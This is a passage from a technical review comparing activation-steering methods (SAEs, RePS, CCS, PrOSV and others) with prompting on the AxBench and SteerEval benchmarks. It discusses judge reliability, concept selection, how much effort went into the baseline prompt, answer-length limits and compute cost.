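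The prompt's advantage over simple vectors therefore doesn't depend on gpt-4o-mini. But the comparison leaves out RePS, PrOSV and the other trained methods that come close to the prompt, which are the ones that could have learned gpt-4o-mini's style. To test this, a second judge could rate saved answers from one of these methods and from the prompt. Arad and colleagues paid only $65 to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the answers in their experiment.

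Xenos and colleagues also ran the largest human study among these papers. Twenty-three people rated 296 answers for ten AxBench concepts without knowing which method had produced them. The answers came from CCS, three other steering methods and the unsteered model. People and the Qwen judge ranked the five in the same order, and both gave CCS an average score of 1.01.

Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. The rank correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.55 for the concept, 0.55 for following the instruction and only 0.19 for fluency. When several people rated the same answer for its concept, they gave the same rating only 55 per cent of the time. So a judge like this seems good enough to rank methods whose scores are far apart, but the study can't show that it would correctly rank two methods separated by 0.05. The study also didn't include any prompted answers.

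The low agreement on fluency comes partly from the judge's strictness. People gave 77 per cent of the answers a 2 for fluency, while the judge gave 59 per cent of them a 1. A strict judge may help steering methods, because a method that makes clean text slightly awkward loses no points if the judge gives both versions a 1.

The gpt-4o-mini judge seems similarly strict, since it gave prompted answers from Gemma-2-9B an average fluency rating of only 1.13 and answers from the activation-copying method 1.10. If an answer's other two ratings are 1 and 2, raising its fluency rating from 1 to 2 raises its overall score from 1.2 to 1.5. If human raters gave a 2 for fluency to most of the prompted answers and fewer of the steered ones, prompting's overall score would rise more than steering's.

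Human raters at first marked answers down when the concept seemed out of place, so Xenos and colleagues told them to ignore whether it belonged, as AxBench does. AxBench rewards an answer about drying herbs for bringing in the Golden Gate Bridge, though many readers would probably think the mention makes the answer worse.

### Keeping only the features that change the output

The choice of concepts can change scores even more than the choice of judge. A feature's label describes the text that activates it, but turning the feature up may not make the model write about the same thing. Arad and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains much of the SAEs' poor result.

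They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. One feature at layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". When they turned it up far enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22, whose top words were all forms of "hair", made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

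To find output features, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when they pass it straight to the model's final layer. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up, and check the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens:

P = (1 − rank ÷ number of tokens in the vocabulary) × probability

output score = P(feature turned up) − P(unsteered)

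The output score is 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature. High scores are most common in the last third of the model's layers.

The table gives AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B. The prompt, ReFT-r1 and first SAE rows show the original scores from January 2025. The other rows show scores after Arad and colleagues removed features whose output scores fell below various thresholds.

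| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, original score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a nearly threefold improvement by comparing the filtered scores with the original ones. Compared with the rerun on all features, the filtered scores are 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement was already present in the rerun, before filtering.

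Unlike AxBench, the rerun used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took its test instructions from collections that matched each concept's type, such as school mathematics for mathematical concepts.

Arad and colleagues also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean. As with the MetaSteer totals, averaging first hides outright failures, so it raises scores most for methods that usually fail to include the concept, as SAEs do here.

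Filtering also changes the test, because each AxBench concept belongs to one feature and dropping the feature drops the concept. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remain at each threshold. In a random sample from all layers of both Gemma 2 models, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of features. Few features near the middle of the model have high output scores, so the 0.546 at layer 20 may be based on few concepts. The score's drop from 0.373 to 0.338 before it rose to 0.546 also suggests that few concepts remained.

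The remaining concepts are probably easier than average, because a feature must promote specific words like "hair" to get a high output score, and a prompted model can easily include such words too. The paper compares the filtered SAEs' scores on these concepts with the scores of the prompt, ReFT-r1 and LoRA on all 500, but a fair comparison would score every method on the same remaining concepts. Even in this uncorrected comparison, the best SAE scores are only 51 and 44 per cent of the prompt's.

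### New labels from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the autoencoders but replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with words such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and checked which tag that frequency predicted best.

Their measure of the match is a modified F1 score. If TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it wrongly catches, then

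match = 2·TP ÷ (2·TP + c·FP + FN)

In the ordinary F1 score, c is 1. Here c depends on how common the tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With the setting they chose, c is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1 per cent of posts. At that value, a feature that catches 50 tagged posts, misses 50 and wrongly catches 5 has a match of 0.50 instead of the ordinary 0.65. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum.

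On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums matched AxBench's original LoRA score, which was only about 0.6. Some of this evidence comes from data not used for tuning, because the thresholds were set on layer 32 and seven forums, then also tested on layer 17 and four other forums. The result did not replicate on Llama-3.1-8B, where the features steered poorly.

As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their old Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's. Their test is therefore not much easier than AxBench's, and the gain must come mainly from the choice of features and labels. Both seem to matter. The selected features beat random ones even with their old labels and without the output score, which added only a little.

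The prompt's score also rose with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen think Gemma may understand simpler labels better, since it is easier to write about baseball than about something like "names and places in legal contexts". The features nearly matched the prompt on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from the ratings for fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

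Some of the trained methods' leads over the prompt on Gemma-2-2B may come from AxBench's vague labels, and they could shrink if the concepts were as clear as forum tags. With a vague label, a prompted model has to infer the meaning, while a trained vector is fitted to 72 answers that already show it. But clearer labels might also improve the training answers. Nobody has yet retrained RePS or the later methods on the forum tags, so we don't know whether prompting or the trained methods would gain more.

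### Requiring a minimum quality

The steering score lets a method trade quality for stronger expression of the concept, as the activation-copying method does. One way to limit this trade is to count only results that reach a quality bar.

Xenos and colleagues did this for AxBench. For each concept, they counted a steering strength only if the judge rated both fluency and instruction-following at or above the bar. To keep the comparison fair, they included only concepts for which every method reached the bar on all three models. The table gives the average increase in steering score over the unsteered model, in per cent. CAA is a difference-in-means vector, and RepE, PCA, SEA, Linear-AcT and Angular Steering are other methods that compute an edit from recorded activations.

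| Method | No bar | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 404 | 368 | 303 | 193 | 184 | 91 |
| Linear-AcT | 198 | 182 | 162 | 128 | 138 | 74 |
| PCA | 193 | 180 | 138 | 96 | 119 | 87 |
| CAA | 143 | 129 | 101 | 67 | 67 | 48 |
| RepE | 119 | 109 | 90 | 70 | 69 | 44 |
| Angular Steering | 65 | 64 | 63 | 60 | 67 | 54 |
| SEA | 35 | 35 | 34 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Concepts left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 32 | 11 |

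A quality bar of 1.0 changes little, but a bar of 1.2 removes a quarter of CCS's gain without removing any concepts. The strongest methods lose the most because they have to steer more gently to reach the bar. SEA and Angular Steering barely change the text, so they have little gain to lose.

CCS stays first throughout, but its lead shrinks from 206 percentage points over Linear-AcT with no quality bar to 4 points over PCA at a bar of 1.6. The order of the other methods changes in the paper's table, although the text says it never does. RepE passes CAA at 1.4, and at 1.6 PCA passes Linear-AcT while Angular Steering passes both CAA and RepE. With 11 concepts left, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

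With the bar at 1.7, no concept is left. Xenos and colleagues require the same fraction of the scale, 85 out of 100, in their tests of personality and emotion, and many results pass. A likely reason for the difference is that the judge here rates fluency strictly. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, a fluency bar of 1.2 would exclude even the typical prompted result from Gemma-2-9B. A useful bar would have to be set relative to the unsteered model's ratings, or separately for fluency and relevance.

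The table doesn't include prompting, but earlier ratings suggest which method would benefit from a minimum score for following the instruction. On Gemma-2-2B, the average prompted result would meet a minimum of 1.5, but the average result from the activation-copying method would not. On the 9B model, both would meet it. The minimum could therefore remove much of the trained method's lead on the small model, with less effect on the larger one.

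A looser quality bar can instead make steering look better. Xenos and colleagues also ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B and counted the replies that scored at least 1 for both concept and fluency. CCS starts at 93 per cent and the prompt at 91, although the prompt is clearly ahead on the ordinary steering score. By the end, CCS has fallen to 80 per cent and the prompt to 71. The count ignores how well a reply follows the instruction and gives no extra credit for a rating of 2. With only 30 conversations per method, the final difference could be chance, but it suggests that a prompt at the start of a conversation may lose some of its effect over time.

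The result also depends on the kind of target. CCS vectors lose to a prompt on AxBench's concepts, but with the bar at 85 they beat the one-sentence prompt on all three models for broad traits (personality traits and emotions). On Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 82.4 against the prompt's 70.4 for personality, and 89.4 against 76.7 for emotions.

### Broad and exact targets on SteerEval

SteerEval tests this difference directly. On Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector matched the prompt on the broadest targets but not on the finest-grained ones. The pattern was stronger in the two other models that Xu and colleagues tested.

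The benchmark divides personality, sentiment and language features into three levels each, with eight concepts per level, for a total of 72. The levels are broad targets, ways of expressing them, and exact words. At the middle level for autonomy, for example, the model should present decisions as the speaker's own choice. Each concept has 70 pairs of training answers, and the answers in each pair differ as little as possible apart from the concept.

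SteerEval also avoids a weakness of AxBench, because its training and test questions come from the same process and trained vectors therefore aren't tested on a new kind of question. Xu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the questions so they wouldn't hint at the target. gpt-4.1-mini again gives scores from 0 to 4, and the table averages them over the three subject areas.

| Model and method | Broad intent | Way of expressing it | Exact words |
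|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompt | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompt with three examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt with three examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |
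| Llama-3.1-8B, RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |

For broad targets, RePS and the plain prompt score within 0.06 of each other on every model. For exact words, RePS gets 61 per cent of the prompt's score on Gemma, 37 per cent on Llama and 33 per cent on Qwen. The paper's text gives slightly lower averages for RePS on Gemma than its table does, but the drop from broad targets to exact words is about as steep.

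RePS still has trouble with precise targets here, even though the training and test questions match, so the mismatch between training and test instructions on AxBench can't be the only reason vectors trail prompts. Stronger steering doesn't fix the problem. In one example, it made the answers worse, and the required wording still didn't appear reliably.

At the middle level, the result depends on the subject. When the target is a way of expressing personality, RePS beats the plain prompt on all three models, for example by 3.48 to 3.21 on Gemma. For language features, such as immediately paraphrasing a sentence, it loses by 2.16 to 3.03 on the same model. A vector that pushes every token in the same direction can more easily change the tone of a whole answer, as expressing personality does, than produce a paraphrase at a particular point.

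That explanation is a reason to test methods whose edits vary between tokens, such as FLAS or the token-specific version of the activation-copying method. Xu and colleagues tested only RePS, DiffMean and PCA, so it isn't clear whether the newer methods would do better on exact words. In their tests, adding three example pairs to the prompt raised its score at every level on Qwen and Llama. Even on the broad targets, where the plain prompt only tied with RePS, the prompt with examples beat it by 0.29 on Qwen and 0.46 on Llama.

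## How much effort went into the prompt

Worked examples clearly improved the prompt on SteerEval for two of the three models. Most AxBench papers, however, compare their methods with a plainer prompt that gpt-4o-mini writes in a single attempt. Several trained methods tie with that prompt or lead it by less than 0.05, so even a modestly better prompt could change the result.

### One draft for each concept

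AxBench inserts the concept's label into a short template and sends it to gpt-4o-mini. The template requests a prompt that will make another model refer to the concept, even if the reference doesn't answer the question or seems out of context. gpt-4o-mini may include examples in the prompt. It runs at temperature 1.0, so a second request would produce different wording, but AxBench makes only one request and puts the reply unchanged before the user's instruction.

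The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* average 93 tokens. A short one asks the model to include references to programming constructs and data structures, even if they don't relate directly to the question. A longer one from Stanford NLP is for the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". It tells the model to weave this concept into its replies, for example by mentioning the joy of a sunny day if the question is about the weather, or the pleasures of teamwork if it is about work. A full worked example would rarely fit into 93 tokens, since the average training answer in AxBench is about 100 tokens long.

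With this prompt, Gemma-2-9B explained natural selection by comparing nature to an artist chiselling a sculpture, then described birds with different beaks. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Steering with a ReFT-r1 vector for the same concept produced a description of a vibrant meadow full of birdsong, which scored 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall.

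gpt-4o-mini's instructions for writing the prompt don't quite match its instructions for judging. As the writer, it has to get the concept in even where it seems out of place. As the judge, it should give a 2 only if the concept fits in naturally, and a 1 if the mention is awkward. A developer who had read the judge's instructions would ask for a prominent and natural mention. In the natural selection example, a concept rating of 2 would have raised the score from 1.5 to 2.

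### The search that steering gets

For every concept, AxBench tries a steering vector at 14 strengths and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Jørgensen and Hansen tried their autoencoder features at 20 strengths, with 20 answers at each. That makes 400 answers per concept, compared with 20 from a single prompt. They explain that prompting has no parameters to select. A prompt has no strength to set, but a developer can change its wording, and most people who depend on a prompt try more than one version.

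Some of this search only makes up for a weakness of steering, since a vector at the wrong strength fails completely, while a first draft of a prompt often works. Several of the best results didn't need the search. PrOSV learns its steering factor during training, FLAS used the same setting for every concept, and the method that copies the prompt's activations beat the prompt even with one factor for all concepts.

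These methods have another advantage, though, because they learn from example answers. PrOSV and the copying method learn from 72 answers per concept, all written to include that concept, while gpt-4o-mini writes the steering prompt from the concept's label alone. Researchers also tune the training settings. Wu and colleagues searched widely for good RePS settings but report no comparable search over prompt templates.

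### What a tuned prompt would involve

The simplest fair test would treat drafts of the prompt as AxBench treats strengths:

1. Ask gpt-4o-mini for 14 drafts of the steering prompt.
2. Have the model answer the five selection instructions with each draft.
3. Let the judge rate the 70 answers, and keep the draft with the highest average.
4. Report that draft's score on the other five instructions.

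The ratings for this would cost about $13 for all 500 concepts, or about 2.5 cents for the 210 ratings each concept needs. This assumes that each rating takes about 400 tokens of input and 100 of output, at the gpt-4o-mini prices Stanford NLP lists of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The steered model would also have to write the answers, as it does for a vector.

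The benefit depends on how much the drafts differ. Let s be the standard deviation of the drafts' true scores for one concept, and e the standard deviation of single answers written with the same draft. If both are roughly normally distributed, then

expected gain ≈ 1.70 × s² ÷ √(s² + e²/5)

The highest of 14 normal values lies 1.70 standard deviations above the mean on average, and e²/5 is the noise from judging each draft on only five answers. If e is 0.65, which seems plausible for scores between 0 and 2, the gain is 0.06 when s is 0.1 and 0.19 when s is 0.2. The AxBench papers don't report s, but a gain of 0.06 would cancel the copying method's lead of 0.045 on Gemma-2-9B, and a gain of 0.19 would cancel its lead of 0.140 on Gemma-2-2B. The copying method might improve too, since it would have a better prompt to copy.

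Another option is to put some of the 72 training examples into the prompt. Each example, an instruction and its answer, takes about 120 tokens, so adding three would lengthen the average prompt from 93 tokens to about 450. The SteerEval results suggest that adding examples helps some models a lot but hardly helps Gemma-2-9B, the model where the AxBench comparison is closest.

Software can also do the tuning. In DSPy, a programming library, the developer specifies a task and a way of scoring it, and an optimiser looks for prompts that score well. One such optimiser, MIPRO, drafts several instructions, collects several sets of worked examples, and tries combinations of the two on small batches, using the scores so far to choose what to try next. On AxBench it could use the judge's steering score directly. It might then find prompts that raise the score without improving the steering, for example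 by making the model name the concept in every sentence. Testing on separate instructions guards against lucky scores but wouldn't prevent this problem. Selecting a steering vector's strength carries a milder form of the same risk.

Wu and colleagues did use DSPy and MIPRO, but to write extra training examples for steering vectors, and gained very little. They also had a stronger kind of prompt that they did not use as the baseline for steering. To test whether vectors could suppress a concept, they had a language model rewrite each user request so that it called for the concept, with examples where useful. Unlike a single prompt for all questions, such a rewrite can suit the particular question, but it needs an extra language model call for every request.

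None of the AxBench papers discussed so far selected or optimised the baseline prompt in any of these ways, and a search found no others that did. A stronger model has sometimes written the prompts, however. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used GPT-5.1 to turn 100 AxBench concepts into instructions, but only to create training pairs for vectors. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write their baseline prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, these raised the steering score by 0.844 over the unsteered model, which is more than the standard prompt's total score of 0.731. On the 9B model the rise was 1.028, which doesn't show an improvement over the standard prompt's total of 1.075. The test covered only 50 concepts under somewhat different conditions, so the stronger model may not explain the higher score on Gemma-2-2B. The copying method beat these prompts as well.

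There is also some evidence that careful wording matters little on the 9B model. Xenos and colleagues' one-sentence prompt scored 1.03 there, close to the much longer standard prompts, although a different judge rated it. Jørgensen and Hansen raised the prompt's score by using clearer labels from forum tags, without changing the template. A poor description of the concept may therefore lower the score more than poor phrasing does.

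### Prompt scores from 2B to 32B parameters

The table gives the standard prompt's steering score on each model, with the limit on answer length.

| Model | Concepts | Longest answer | Prompt's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | two lists of 500 | 128 tokens | 0.698 and 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B | two lists of 500 | 128 tokens | 1.075 and 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 128 tokens | 1.060 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 768 tokens | 1.486 |
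| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 768 tokens | 1.547 |

When other groups reran the prompt on the Gemma 2 models, they got nearly the same scores. The drafts for a single concept could still differ a lot in quality, because better and worse drafts cancel out in an average over hundreds of concepts.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* concludes that prompting levels off at Gemma-2-9B, while steering vectors benefit from larger or more capable models. The conclusion rests on similar prompting scores for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B, both with answers of at most 128 tokens. On Gemma-3-12B, with answers of up to 768 tokens, the prompt scores 0.41 higher than on Gemma-2-9B. Concept difficulty probably doesn't explain the rise, because the concepts for Qwen and both Gemma 3 models come from the Gemma-2-9B list. Gemma 3 is a newer model family, which may explain part of the rise, but the higher token limit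 probably explains much of it.

Bao and colleagues also put Qwen's steering prompt in front of the user's request and seem to have left the default system prompt in place. Qwen2.5, unlike Gemma 2, has a separate place for system instructions, and most developers would put a standing instruction there. Doing so might have raised Qwen's score of 1.060, but the effect isn't known.

### Answers of 128 and 768 tokens

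The 128-token limit cut off the answer about natural selection at "It's a beautiful", just as the model seemed about to express the positive sentiment that the prompt asked for. The judge rated only this fragment and gave it 1 for the concept.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the 128-token limit on answers made prompting look worse than it is, especially on larger models. They tested longer answers on only three concepts, and the results supported this. For Gemma 3, they therefore used a limit of 768 tokens, at which prompting scored highest on average. This is a rare case of researchers choosing a setting to help prompting. For Gemma 2, Wu and colleagues kept the 128-token limit so that their scores would stay comparable with the original ones.

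Longer answers leave more room for the concept, but part of the rise in scores may come from the judge. Wu and colleagues also tried training without the marker that ends an answer, which presumably makes a model keep writing. Steering scores went up, and they suspect the judge rates longer text higher.

Many of the trained methods' ties and wins were measured under the short limit, including HyperSteer's tie on concepts from its training data, both of the copying method's leads, and PrOSV's narrow lead on Qwen2.5-32B. If longer answers help the prompt more than they help these methods, some of the leads would disappear. FLAS is different because its answers were already allowed to be twice as long as the prompt's.

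The trained methods may gain less, for two reasons. First, they were trained on short example answers, averaging about 100 tokens for methods trained on single concepts and at most 64 tokens for HyperSteer and FLAS, which were trained on the larger Concept16k collection. Answers of 768 tokens would be far longer than those examples. Second, a vector applied to every token affects the output for as long as the model writes, which could make a long answer drift further and further from the question.

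The RePS scores are some evidence the other way. The vector gets about the same fraction of the prompt's score on Gemma-2-9B with short answers as on the two Gemma 3 models with long ones. If longer answers raise both methods' scores in proportion, a tie at 128 tokens would still be a tie at 768. But the models differ in other ways, so a proper check would run the prompt and a trained method on the same model at both lengths. That would be easy for PrOSV on Qwen2.5-32B, since the trained vectors are public.

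### What prompts and vectors cost to run

A steering vector that scores the same as a prompt could still be worth using if it took much less compute to run. Zhengxuan Wu examined this in a July 2025 analysis from the Stanford NLP Group, after finding that many papers claimed without much support that steering needs little compute.

A prompt takes up memory because the model has to store its keys and values. For a prompt of x tokens, a model with L layers, and keys and values of dₖ and dᵥ numbers, that comes to

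numbers stored = x·(dₖ + dᵥ)·L

Every token in the context takes up the same amount of this memory, so the prompt's share of the memory equals its share of the tokens. A 93-token prompt takes up 2.3 per cent of a 4,096-token context and 0.6 per cent of a 16,384-token one. Wu's estimate of less than 1 per cent beyond 16,000 tokens is right for an average AxBench prompt but too low for a 400-token prompt, which takes up 2.4 per cent of the longer context. A tuned prompt with three full examples would take up 2.7 per cent.

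The prompt also adds computation for every token the model writes, because each new token attends to the prompt. Wu's formula for the added share, with C for the total context length and H for the width of the model, is

added share = x·(2dₖ + dᵥ) ÷ [4H² + C·(2dₖ + dᵥ)]

For a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, Wu's text puts the share at 0.0001 per cent and the table beside it at 0.008 per cent. Neither follows from the formula. With Wu's values for a typical model of 7 billion parameters (H = 4,096 and dₖ = dᵥ = 64), the calculation is

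50 × 192 = 9,600

4 × 4,096² + 16,384 × 192 = 70,254,592

9,600 ÷ 70,254,592 ≈ 0.014 per cent

In Wu's table, the share also falls from 0.20 per cent at 512 tokens to 0.008 per cent at 16,384. The formula gives about 0.014 per cent throughout that range, because the fixed term 4H² is much larger than the rest.

Even 0.014 per cent is probably too low, because the formula uses keys and values of only 64 numbers per layer, about enough for one attention head, and leaves out the feed-forward layers. Bao and colleagues' formula for Llama-2-7B, which has the same width, counts every head and the feed-forward layers. It gives 0.12 per cent for the same prompt and context, which is still too little for a user to notice.

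The next table compares the methods using Wu's formulas and values, with the prompt's computation recalculated. LoRA and LoReFT have rank 8 and act on one layer.

| Method | Numbers stored | Added memory, 4,096-token context | Added computation per written token, 16,384-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 100 tokens | 409,600 | 2.4% | 0.027% |
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
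| LoRA | 65,536 | 0.39% | 0.003% |
| LoReFT | 65,536 | 0.39% | 0 |

The vector uses a hundredth of the prompt's memory and less than a hundredth of its added computation. But the prompt uses little of either, so the vector saves only about 2.4 per cent of the memory for the context and less than 0.03 per cent of the computation for each generated token. LoReFT adds nothing while the model generates tokens because it edits only the tokens of the user's request. FLAS, another trained method, makes each generated token take 52 per cent longer on Gemma-2-2B, a far larger slowdown than a prompt causes.

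Wu's formula leaves out the work of reading the prompt before the answer begins, which is the main work the prompt adds when requests are short. With a 20-token request and a 128-token answer, a 100-token steering prompt raises the number of tokens the model processes from 148 to 248, or about two thirds more computation. With a 16,000-token request, the steering prompt accounts for only 0.77 per cent of the reading, according to Bao and colleagues' formula.

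A server can avoid most of this extra computation by computing the steering prompt's keys and values once and reusing them, because the prompt comes first and is the same in every request. Even without reuse, 93 extra tokens cost only about $14 per million requests at gpt-4o-mini's input price.

A developer also has to train and store a vector or adapter for every concept, and needs software that can access the model's internals. Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights removes the extra computation needed to run it, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is impractical when one server handles many adapters for different uses, and that swapping adapters between requests slows the model down. With a prompt, a developer can change the concept by editing a few sentences.

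Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to replace a prompt with a vector, except perhaps for very short requests on a server that can't reuse the prompt. Compute doesn't rule out using both either, and adding steering to a prompt improved rule-following in *Steer Like the LLM*.
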